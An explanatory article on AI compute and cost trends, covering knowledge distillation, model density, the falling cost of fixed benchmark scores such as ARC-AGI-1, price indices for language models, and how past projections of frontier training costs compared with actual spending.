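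Take a teacher like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and a student with 7 billion parameters that learns from 500 billion tokens. Training the teacher takes 588 × 10²¹ FLOP. Running it over the student's text takes 70 × 10²¹, and training the student takes 21 × 10²¹. Suppose that without a teacher, a model of the student's size would need five times as much text to reach the same loss, which would take 105 × 10²¹ FLOP. (The factor of five is invented for the example.)

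A developer who wants several students can run the teacher again for each one, or store its probabilities and train every student on the same text. The table gives the compute per student in units of 10²¹ FLOP.

| Students per teacher | Teacher run again for each student | Stored probabilities | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 679 | 679 | 105 |
| 10 | 150 | 87 | 105 |
| 100 | 97 | 28 | 105 |
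| Teacher already paid for | 91 | 21 | 105 |

For a single student, distillation takes more than six times as much compute as ordinary training. It breaks even at 42 students if the teacher has to run again for each one, and between seven and eight if the developer stores the teacher's probabilities. Even without counting the teacher's training, running the teacher takes more than three times as much compute as training the student, so distillation saves only 13% compared with ordinary training. R1's students avoided most of this compute because their training text was short. Writing 4.3 billion tokens with a model like DeepSeek-V3 takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, plus the compute used for answers that DeepSeek threw away.

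Whether to count the teacher's training depends on the purpose of the estimate. A company that already sells access to a large model can reasonably leave it out when deciding how to make a smaller version, but an estimate of the compute the whole industry used to get both models has to include it.

### The price of a new level

Projections of the cost of reaching a new level of performance usually cannot include the saving from distillation, because no model at that level exists to act as a teacher. When Thompson and colleagues estimated that 5% error on ImageNet would cost $1 billion, the best model was at 9%, and nobody could have distilled a 5% model from it. The first developer to reach 5% would have to pay for ordinary training, less any savings from other improvements. Distillation could then make the second model with that accuracy much cheaper. A forecaster who measured how quickly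 followers' costs fell and applied the same rate to the leader would expect new levels to become affordable sooner than they would. Estimates of catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability, could lead to this error if their samples include many distilled models.

A student can sometimes outperform its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, and it can also happen when the student is trained on the teacher's answers after they have been checked. When R1-Zero answered each competition problem many times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, so a model's selected answers can be better than its typical ones. DeepSeek used this when it trained the final R1 on filtered answers from a partly trained version. The method works best for problems whose answers a program can check, and generating enough answers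 adds to the cost of training.

Thompson and colleagues objected that compressing a network mostly makes it cheaper to run, not to train. They were writing about other methods, such as removing connections, but the objection also applies to much of distillation. DistilBERT was cheaper to run than BERT, but it was distilled from BERT, which Google still had to train.

The objection is weaker for a developer who comes second, since a student model can need far less training than one that learns without a teacher. It is also weaker now that training involves so much running of the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes millions of answers and then learns from them. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations as learning from it, so running the model took about a quarter of the arithmetic in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. A smaller model or a more efficient way to run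 it would have lowered the training cost. But this is only a quarter of one stage, and the objection still holds for the initial training of a frontier model.

Distilled models can also distort a regression like the one in the MIT study. Thompson and colleagues added up the compute for pre-training, training, fine-tuning and any automated design searches, but their formulas have no separate term for a teacher model. If a sample includes distilled models without their teachers' compute, small training runs appear to achieve high scores, and extra compute looks less useful than it is.

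### Capability per parameter

Small models have improved much faster than distillation alone can explain. To measure this, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family, trained on a trillion tokens, would need to reach the same test scores. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

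To find the effective parameters, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models and fitted a scaling law for their loss on the answers to test questions. They then used larger models to fit a curve relating loss to test score. With these two fits, they converted each model's score to a loss, and that loss to a size. They applied this method to 29 open models released since February 2023, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 95 days, a 14-fold increase per year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched Mistral-7B, which was four months older and almost three times as large.

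This "densing law" describes model size, which largely determines running cost, and is much less informative about training. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density mainly to more and better training text. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The density of the first Llama was below 0.1, and the densest models of 2024 reached about 3. If a model needs a thirtieth of the parameters but ten times as much text, its training compute falls only threefold.

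The method may also exaggerate the gains of the best small models. Under the reference family's scaling law, a model trained on a trillion tokens keeps some loss however large it is. As a model's loss approaches that limit, its effective parameter count grows towards infinity, much as the compute needed for ImageNet grew without limit near the ceiling in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers had trained on material similar to the tests, which would also raise the measured density.

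Distillation contributed less to the trend than one might expect. Xiao and colleagues compared five distilled or trimmed models with the larger originals and found that four were less dense, while Google's Gemma-2-9B was denser. The researchers suspect that developers did not train the other four for long enough.

Newer evidence suggests that the number of parameters needed for some abilities does not fall over time. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports how well 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 answered factual questions. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. If density had doubled every three and a half months, models of the same size should also have gained about 15 points a year. They gained 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small student model may therefore match a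 large teacher at mathematics and still know far fewer facts, so how much a follower saves depends on which abilities it needs to match.

### Rivals as unwilling teachers

A follower can distill a competitor's model by buying its answers and training on them. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this after R1's release in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic also called distillation a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use on their own models.

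Sixteen million exchanges is about 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's collection for R1, which is enough to matter. But Anthropic's count does not show how much the answers improved the three companies' models. The accusers are also competitors who have an interest in the outcome, and Semafor notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people have accused the American companies of training on other people's work without permission.

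If the accusations are correct, the published training costs of some cheap models don't reflect their reliance on stronger models. The $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, for example, would be a poor guide to what a company would have to spend without a stronger model to learn from. Cheap copying could also reduce spending at the frontier, because developers would have less time to earn back the cost of a new model before others matched it.

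The leading developers are trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers direct collection fairly easy to stop, but thinks it is much harder to stop distillers from buying other customers' conversations. Even if developers stopped both, followers could still download open models such as R1 and use them as teachers.

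## The falling cost of a fixed test score

Distillation is one of several reasons a test score gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at about $27 a puzzle. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for 49 cents a puzzle. Estimates of how fast such costs fall range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year, largely because they measure different costs.

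### From $27 to 49 cents a puzzle

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, covers two runs of OpenAI's o3 preview on 100 unpublished puzzles. The model made six attempts at each puzzle in one run and 1,024 in the other. A forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), gives the results for Google's two November 2025 models, and ARC Prize has since verified a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

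| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | November 2025 | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

The costs for o3 are estimates, because OpenAI later sold a different version. ARC Prize multiplies the number of tokens in each run by the price of a similar model. Its first estimate for the larger run was about $3,000 a puzzle. In March 2025 it switched to the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, which raised the estimate to possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Since December 2025 it has used o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives $4,560. The smaller run comes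 to about $200 a puzzle at o1-pro's price, so the fall from there to Gemini 3 Pro's 49 cents is about 400-fold. At o3-pro's price, the fall is 54-fold.

The choice of score matters even more. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats both of o3's scores for 52 cents, so the cost of reaching 75% has fallen about 50-fold since December 2024 and the cost of reaching 87.5% nearly 9,000-fold. OpenAI had used 170 times as many tokens to gain the last 12 points, and a model that no longer needs so many attempts avoids that whole expense. The price of a first success may also be a poor guide to the lowest price available. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's small o4-mini scored 21% for about five cents a puzzle, while the older o1-pro needed about $11 for a similar result.

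These are all inference costs, and several factors lowered them together. In its cheaper run, o3 used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. At $80 per million tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's 49 cents per puzzle would buy only about 6,000, so it must have used fewer tokens, cheaper tokens or both. The price of a token depends on the model's size, the chips and the seller's profit margin.

Training aimed at the test also plays a part. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC Prize's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Specialised programs already did well with very little compute. By December 2024, a large ensemble of entries to ARC Prize's public contest scored 81% on another hidden set of puzzles. The $27 was therefore the price of getting such a score from a general-purpose model. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so o3 cost more than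 a person, while Gemini 3 Pro cost a tenth as much as a person.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A single test can't give a long record, because models go from failing it to nearly perfect scores within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work. They assumed that

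score of model m on test b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took several tests link the tests together, and 1,324 scores from 179 models were enough to estimate all the values at once. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

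To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that capability grows with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because Meta trained the different sizes in each generation with the same recipe. With k fixed, b can be calculated for every other model. Among the models that set new records, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

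The result is very sensitive to k, which divides the exponent. The rate is about 4-fold a year with the Llama 2 value of k, 0.20, and about 20-fold with the Llama 3.1 value, 0.12. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed and kept it in the average. Their full range is from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. They also estimated k from all the models together, which gave a rate of 2.7-fold a year. This is probably too low, because some of the improvement from better methods is counted as an effect of compute.

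As a check, the researchers looked for actual models that matched an earlier one with less training compute. They sorted models into narrow bands of capability and, within each band, fitted a line through those that used less compute than any before them. Across the ten bands, the compute needed fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider this less reliable than their main method. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the gain would be 240-million-fold.

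### Catching up and moving ahead

The check measures catch-up progress by followers. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods make to the best model a given amount of compute can produce. Measuring it requires knowing what the old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with them, so researchers have to extrapolate from families of models, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with Llama.

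Either rate can be faster. Followers can distill the leader's model, and they know that the goal is achievable and often roughly how to reach it. But a better method can bring larger gains at the frontier than for followers, as on the fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers.

The highest recent estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It measures progress in catching up with earlier models, using models from 2023 to 2025. The eight-month halving time for language models is equivalent to roughly threefold a year, but it covers only initial training up to 2023, while the newer models also benefit from the training that follows.

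The method resembles the check by Ho, Denain and colleagues. The author took scores from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. For each level of the index, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The median rate is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is 57-fold.

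A single score level accounts for much of the difference between the weighted average and the median. The compute needed to reach a score of 45 fell at a rate of about 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months of 2025. Without that level, the weighted average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median is the better summary of these data because such outliers hardly affect it. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold reduction in the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

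Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments on MIRI's post that its result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both were widely thought to have needed a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make them easy to overtake. When the post's author repeated the analysis without them, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his objection was wrong.

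Shah still thought the estimate was too high, because later developers are more likely to have trained with the tests in mind and the tests' questions spread into training text over time. Reasoning models also score better by using more compute for each answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. But Shah agreed that threefold is too low for catching up to an existing score, and forecast a fall of about 13-fold for one score over the year to September 2026.

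### Price per token and price per task

Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies publish them, usually per million tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

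A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses. Both of o3's runs on ARC-AGI-1 cost $80 per million tokens, for example, but one cost 170 times as much per puzzle as the other. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimated the cost of running a whole test. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's evaluations by the lowest price on archived Artificial Analysis pages from April 2024 to November 2025. It then fitted the logarithm of that cost to the date and the model's score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

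The cost of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). For a mock mathematics competition, it fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software, there were only 13 data points, too few to rule out a rise in cost. The cost also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones, by 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

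To separate better methods from shrinking profit margins, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues repeated the fit with open models, which any company can download and host. Competition should keep the prices of those models close to the cost of running them. The rate was about 4.6-fold a year on both tests. After dividing by 1.43 for cheaper chips, they attributed the remaining threefold to algorithms, a category that includes better data and distillation. (They took chip costs to fall by 30% a year. The source they cite says in its title that performance per dollar rises by 30%, which would make the remainder about 3.5-fold.)

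This figure depends heavily on including only the best-value models. Across all open models with GPQA scores, the cost at a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the fall in chip prices alone. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for speed or abilities the test doesn't cover. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model would still get the larger saving.

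Over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test. Each trend is based on only a few record-holding models, but an increase is plausible because those models were larger and wrote much longer answers. Holding running costs constant cut the best-value models' rate of improvement on GPQA by about half, but made little difference on the mathematics test.

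The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps models mainly by teaching them to use longer answers, so high running costs will persist. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited. The price data fit both positions, because matching a past record score gets cheaper while the model that sets the next record costs more to run.

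### An index that covers the whole market

Most price studies follow the cheapest model that reaches some score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead estimated how prices changed across all the models on sale, as a statistics office might. The index covers January 2025 to July 2026 and comes from a regression of the form

log(price per token) = a + β × capability + an effect for each month

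where capability comes from a scale similar to the one in the Rosetta Stone paper. The monthly effects show how the price of a constant capability changed. It fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on the market. Existing models got 7% cheaper each year, and nearly all the savings came from new models that performed better for a similar price. Half of the total decline came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall.

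Average prices rose slightly, so the whole decline depends on how much more capable the newer models were. Their improvement could be overstated if some were trained on the test questions. Zhu checked nine of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones, and six behaved differently for models from different years, as they would if questions had leaked. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them. In the version of the index that ignores measurement error, the annual fall shrank from 59% to 32%. Under Zhu's main method, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

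The same weakness could affect the sixfold estimate. Stretching only the part of the Rosetta Stone scale with recent models would inflate the rate, though stretching the whole scale would not, since b and k would grow in proportion. Ho, Denain and colleagues did test whether models looked more capable on tests that developers advertise than on other tests. The difference was 0.12 units, equivalent to about doubling the training compute, and was not statistically significant.

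Zhu's first version, from August 2026, also reported a result for the price of a completed task, which the November revision withdraws. Artificial Analysis had measured how many tokens each model used per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had applied those counts to every earlier month. The intervals allow for either a rise or a fall, so the data do not establish whether tasks got cheaper at a given capability.

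### Why the rates differ

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. Zhu describes this price as the cost of completing tasks by the cheapest available route, which includes choosing how long a model reasons.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Period | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a capability | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
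| MIRI | Training compute for followers | 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (average) | 2–200× (forecast) |
| Epoch AI, token prices | Price per token at a fixed score | 2023–2025 | varies by score | 9–900× |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 5–10× | 2.4–26× |
| Epoch AI, task prices | Cheapest way to complete a task | since 2023 | 13× | – |
| Zhu | Price per token, all models on sale | 2025–2026 | 1.7× | 1.1–2.4× |

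The two rows on training measure compute, not the prices buyers pay. Training a small model past the compute-optimal point lowers running costs but not training costs, so prices can fall faster than training compute. Reasoning models have the opposite effect, because they can reach a score with less training but more tokens per answer. The rates of decline in training compute and in prices are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

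The widest gap between the price estimates, Epoch AI's 13-fold against Zhu's 1.7-fold, is only partly due to Epoch AI following the cheapest model. When Zhu tracked the lowest price among models above a given level of capability, it fell 1.6-fold a year for a middling level and 2.3-fold for a higher one. The period probably matters more, because Epoch AI's estimate starts in 2023, when few companies sold such models, while Zhu's starts in 2025 and includes seven months without a decline. Measuring price per task instead of per token could also widen the gap, but Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

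Estimates of training compute are also incomplete, because several leading companies no longer say how much they use. MIRI's analysis leaves out OpenAI's o1 for this reason. Its author says o1 was probably the first model to reach Grok 3's level and may have needed less compute. If so, the analysis overstates how much compute later models saved. Shah expects missing models to make such estimates understate the savings instead. Neither can check, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute o1 took.

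## The cost of the largest training runs, projected and actual

Matching an old score became cheaper, but developers kept spending more on their largest training runs. In 2018, OpenAI measured how fast the compute used in those runs was growing. Ryan Carey, and later two researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), projected when that growth would become unaffordable. On the CSET projection, a single run in 2026 would have cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. But growth had slowed at about the time OpenAI measured it, and xAI's Grok 4, one of the most expensive models of 2025, cost about $500 million to train.

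### Tenfold growth every year

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute of well-known models since 2012. Where a paper gave enough detail, the researchers counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and running time, usually assuming that the chips had worked at a third of their capacity. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, took about 1,860. That is an increase of more than 300,000-fold, or 18 doublings in a little over five years, one every 3.4 months. OpenAI originally wrote 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

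OpenAI attributed the growth partly to better chips but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit the growth eventually, but cautioned against being confident that it would stop soon. It named algorithmic innovation as a separate cause of progress and left it out of the measurement because it was hard to track. Some of the methods it listed, such as training on huge batches of examples, had increased the compute of the largest runs by making it useful to add more chips.

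Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same data. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each increase in compute had contributed less to progress than they thought, and the growth would reach a limit sooner. Some of the progress since 2012 came from better algorithms rather than compute, which strengthens the first part of this argument.

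### When the money would run out

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments. He assumed that compute would keep growing about tenfold a year and that the price of an operation would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run, he calculated, would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research each year, after about 3.7 to 4.6 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, after 4.9 to 6.0 years. The United States spent about that share of GDP on the Manhattan Project at its peak. If specialised chips made compute another 1,000 times cheaper, growth could continue for three or four more years, so Carey's overall estimate of how long it could last was 3.5 to 10 years.

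The calculation contains a small error. Carey found that compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years, but then used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, which should be 1.03. With the correct figure, a company would reach $20 billion after 3.5 to 4.2 years.

Carey's cost calculation leaves out algorithmic efficiency. He asked how long compute could keep growing at a given rate, and a better algorithm does not lower the price of an operation. Efficiency matters only in the second half of his essay, where he compares future training runs with the computation in a human brain and assumes a way of learning as efficient as the brain's.

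Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, the CSET report, extended OpenAI's trend using the price of renting Google's TPU chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day at top speed. On that trend, the largest run at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. The cost would have passed the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023. By October 2024 it would have passed $450 billion, the modern equivalent of a year of the Apollo programme. They then calculated when one run would cost more than US GDP:

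| Compute per dollar | Date when one run costs more than US GDP |
|---|---|
| Constant | June 2026 |
| Doubles every four years | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | May 2027 |

Cheaper chips make little difference because halving their price offsets only one doubling of compute, and on this trend compute doubles every 3.4 months. Even if compute per dollar doubled every year, a run would cost more than GDP by the end of the decade.

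Lohn and Musser thought the supply of chips might run out first. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. If the trend had continued, a single run by December 2025 would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They also warned that as models grew, passing data between chips would take more and more time.

They also left efficiency out of these dates, but discussed it at more length than Carey or OpenAI. They expected progress to "rest far more on a shift towards efficiency in both algorithms and hardware" than on massive increases in compute, but doubted that this shift would fully compensate for slower growth in compute. The efficiency gains Hernandez and Brown had measured were tiny compared with the growth in compute over the same years. Past progress already included those gains, so methods would have to improve faster than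 before to make up for the slowdown.

### What developers spent

The growth in compute that Lohn and Musser extrapolated had probably already slowed. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. If OpenAI's trend had continued, the largest run in 2021 would have used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

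This result depends heavily on one program, DeepMind's AlphaStar. An earlier estimate of its training compute, 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have put it roughly on the trend. Lyzhov calculated 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP from DeepMind's later paper, and suggested that the earlier estimate had treated hundreds of versions of AlphaStar as if each had trained for the full 14 days. A commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with boards, which lowers the figure to 6 × 10²² FLOP and strengthens the case for a slowdown.

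Lohn and Musser themselves noticed signs that training compute was falling behind the trend. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied, and a trillion-parameter model that Nvidia had outlined would have been a year behind it.

Over a longer period, training compute grew more slowly than OpenAI had measured. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, or about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's more recent figure is fivefold a year.

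Training costs rose more slowly than compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that they grew 2.4-fold a year, based on 41 models that were among the ten largest when they came out. The estimate includes the electricity each run used and the value its chips lost during training, assuming a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. By this method GPT-4 cost $40 million, though buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put GPT-4's cost at "more than" $100 million, according to Fortune (2024).

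The growth rate is also uncertain. Excluding the models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost outsiders have to guess, raises the estimate to about threefold a year. In *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, Cottier and Rahman (2024) give a rate equivalent to 2.8-fold a year.

The table compares three cost estimates with the trend that Lohn and Musser extended, at constant prices. The last two figures in the final column are calculated from the dates in their report.

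| Model | Release | Estimated training cost | Cost on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4.6 million | $9.4 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million to over $100 million | about $9 billion |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about $500 million | about $3 trillion |

An AI company's total spending on compute is much larger than the cost of any one training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's was growing threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers and running experiments.

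### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The largest model is no longer always the most capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier version of GPT had taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If OpenAI had continued that pattern, GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

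In its explanation, Epoch AI distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, from post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut the pre-training needed for the same performance about tenfold. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

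These sums are not estimates of what the two models cost. In a footnote, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million. It also warns that the estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and that the saving varies between tests.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments, training problems and time than the company had. It was under pressure from rivals, including Anthropic, whose models had been consistently better at programming. Epoch AI therefore expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would then raise the total substantially.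 In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

With GPT-5, better methods lowered the cost of a new flagship model, not only the cost of matching an older one. Even so, OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute, including experiments, probably grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates from press reports.

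### How the projections held up

OpenAI's hedged expectation that the growth might well continue for several more years was wrong. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, was less cautious. He told a congressional hearing, quoted by Carey, that he expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technologies.

Carey was right that the trend could not last much beyond a few years, and he presented his dates as upper bounds. But growth slowed when the largest runs cost around $10 million, so his spending limits were never tested. His limit for companies, $20 billion for one experiment, may also have been too low. Anthropic now spends about twice that on compute each year, although no known run has cost close to $20 billion.

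Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that the trend would break by 2024 at the latest, and suspected that it already had. Their estimate for the next big model was also reasonable. They calculated that a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days to train and cost about $200 million. GPT-4 took about 240,000 petaflop/s-days, which would cost about $110 million at the price they assumed.

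They were less accurate about what would come next. GPT-4 took about 66 times as much compute as GPT-3, so massive increases in compute were not over. Efficiency may also have compensated for more of the slowdown than they expected. On OpenAI's trend, compute grows 11.5-fold a year. If efficiency also improves 1.7-fold a year, as it did for matching AlexNet's score, effective compute grows about 20-fold. With compute growing only fivefold a year, efficiency would have to improve fourfold a year to match that, which is within the range estimated for language models. This comparison is rough because it combines a rate for image networks with one for language models.

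The 2.4-fold trend in costs has been more accurate so far. Extending it from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $310 million for July 2025, somewhat less than the estimate for Grok 4, and about $1 billion for the start of 2027. Dario Amodei's forecast was too high. According to Fortune, he suggested in 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might follow by 2025.

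Epoch AI has more recently projected a limit based on construction time. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre and its power supply takes two to three years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Investors are also unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars before seeing returns on the previous expansion. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending had not slowed in this way by late 2026.

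### Why savings led to more spending

GPT-3 and GPT-4 illustrate both effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, which is the access effect. OpenAI used better methods and cheaper chips to build a stronger model, GPT-4, which is the performance effect. It also raised its budget, and by 2023 it had reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, about 20 times the cost of GPT-3.

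The performance effect means that the same money buys a better model, which doesn't by itself explain the larger budgets. Economists call it a rebound effect when greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource. If use grows by a larger factor than the cost per unit falls, total spending rises.

Suppose a developer can choose among three sizes of training run, measured in effective compute, and a better method halves the cost per unit. The revenues in this example are invented.

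| Size (units) | Expected revenue | Profit at $100 million a unit | Profit at $50 million a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| 4 | $500 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| 16 | $1,200 million | −$400 million | $400 million |

At the old cost, the developer makes the most profit from the middle run, so it spends $400 million. At the new cost, it makes the most from the largest run and spends $800 million. A smaller company with $50 million can now afford the smallest run. But if the largest model could earn only $900 million, the developer would stay with the middle size and spend $200 million, half as much as before. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek released R1 were in effect betting on this kind of fall in spending.

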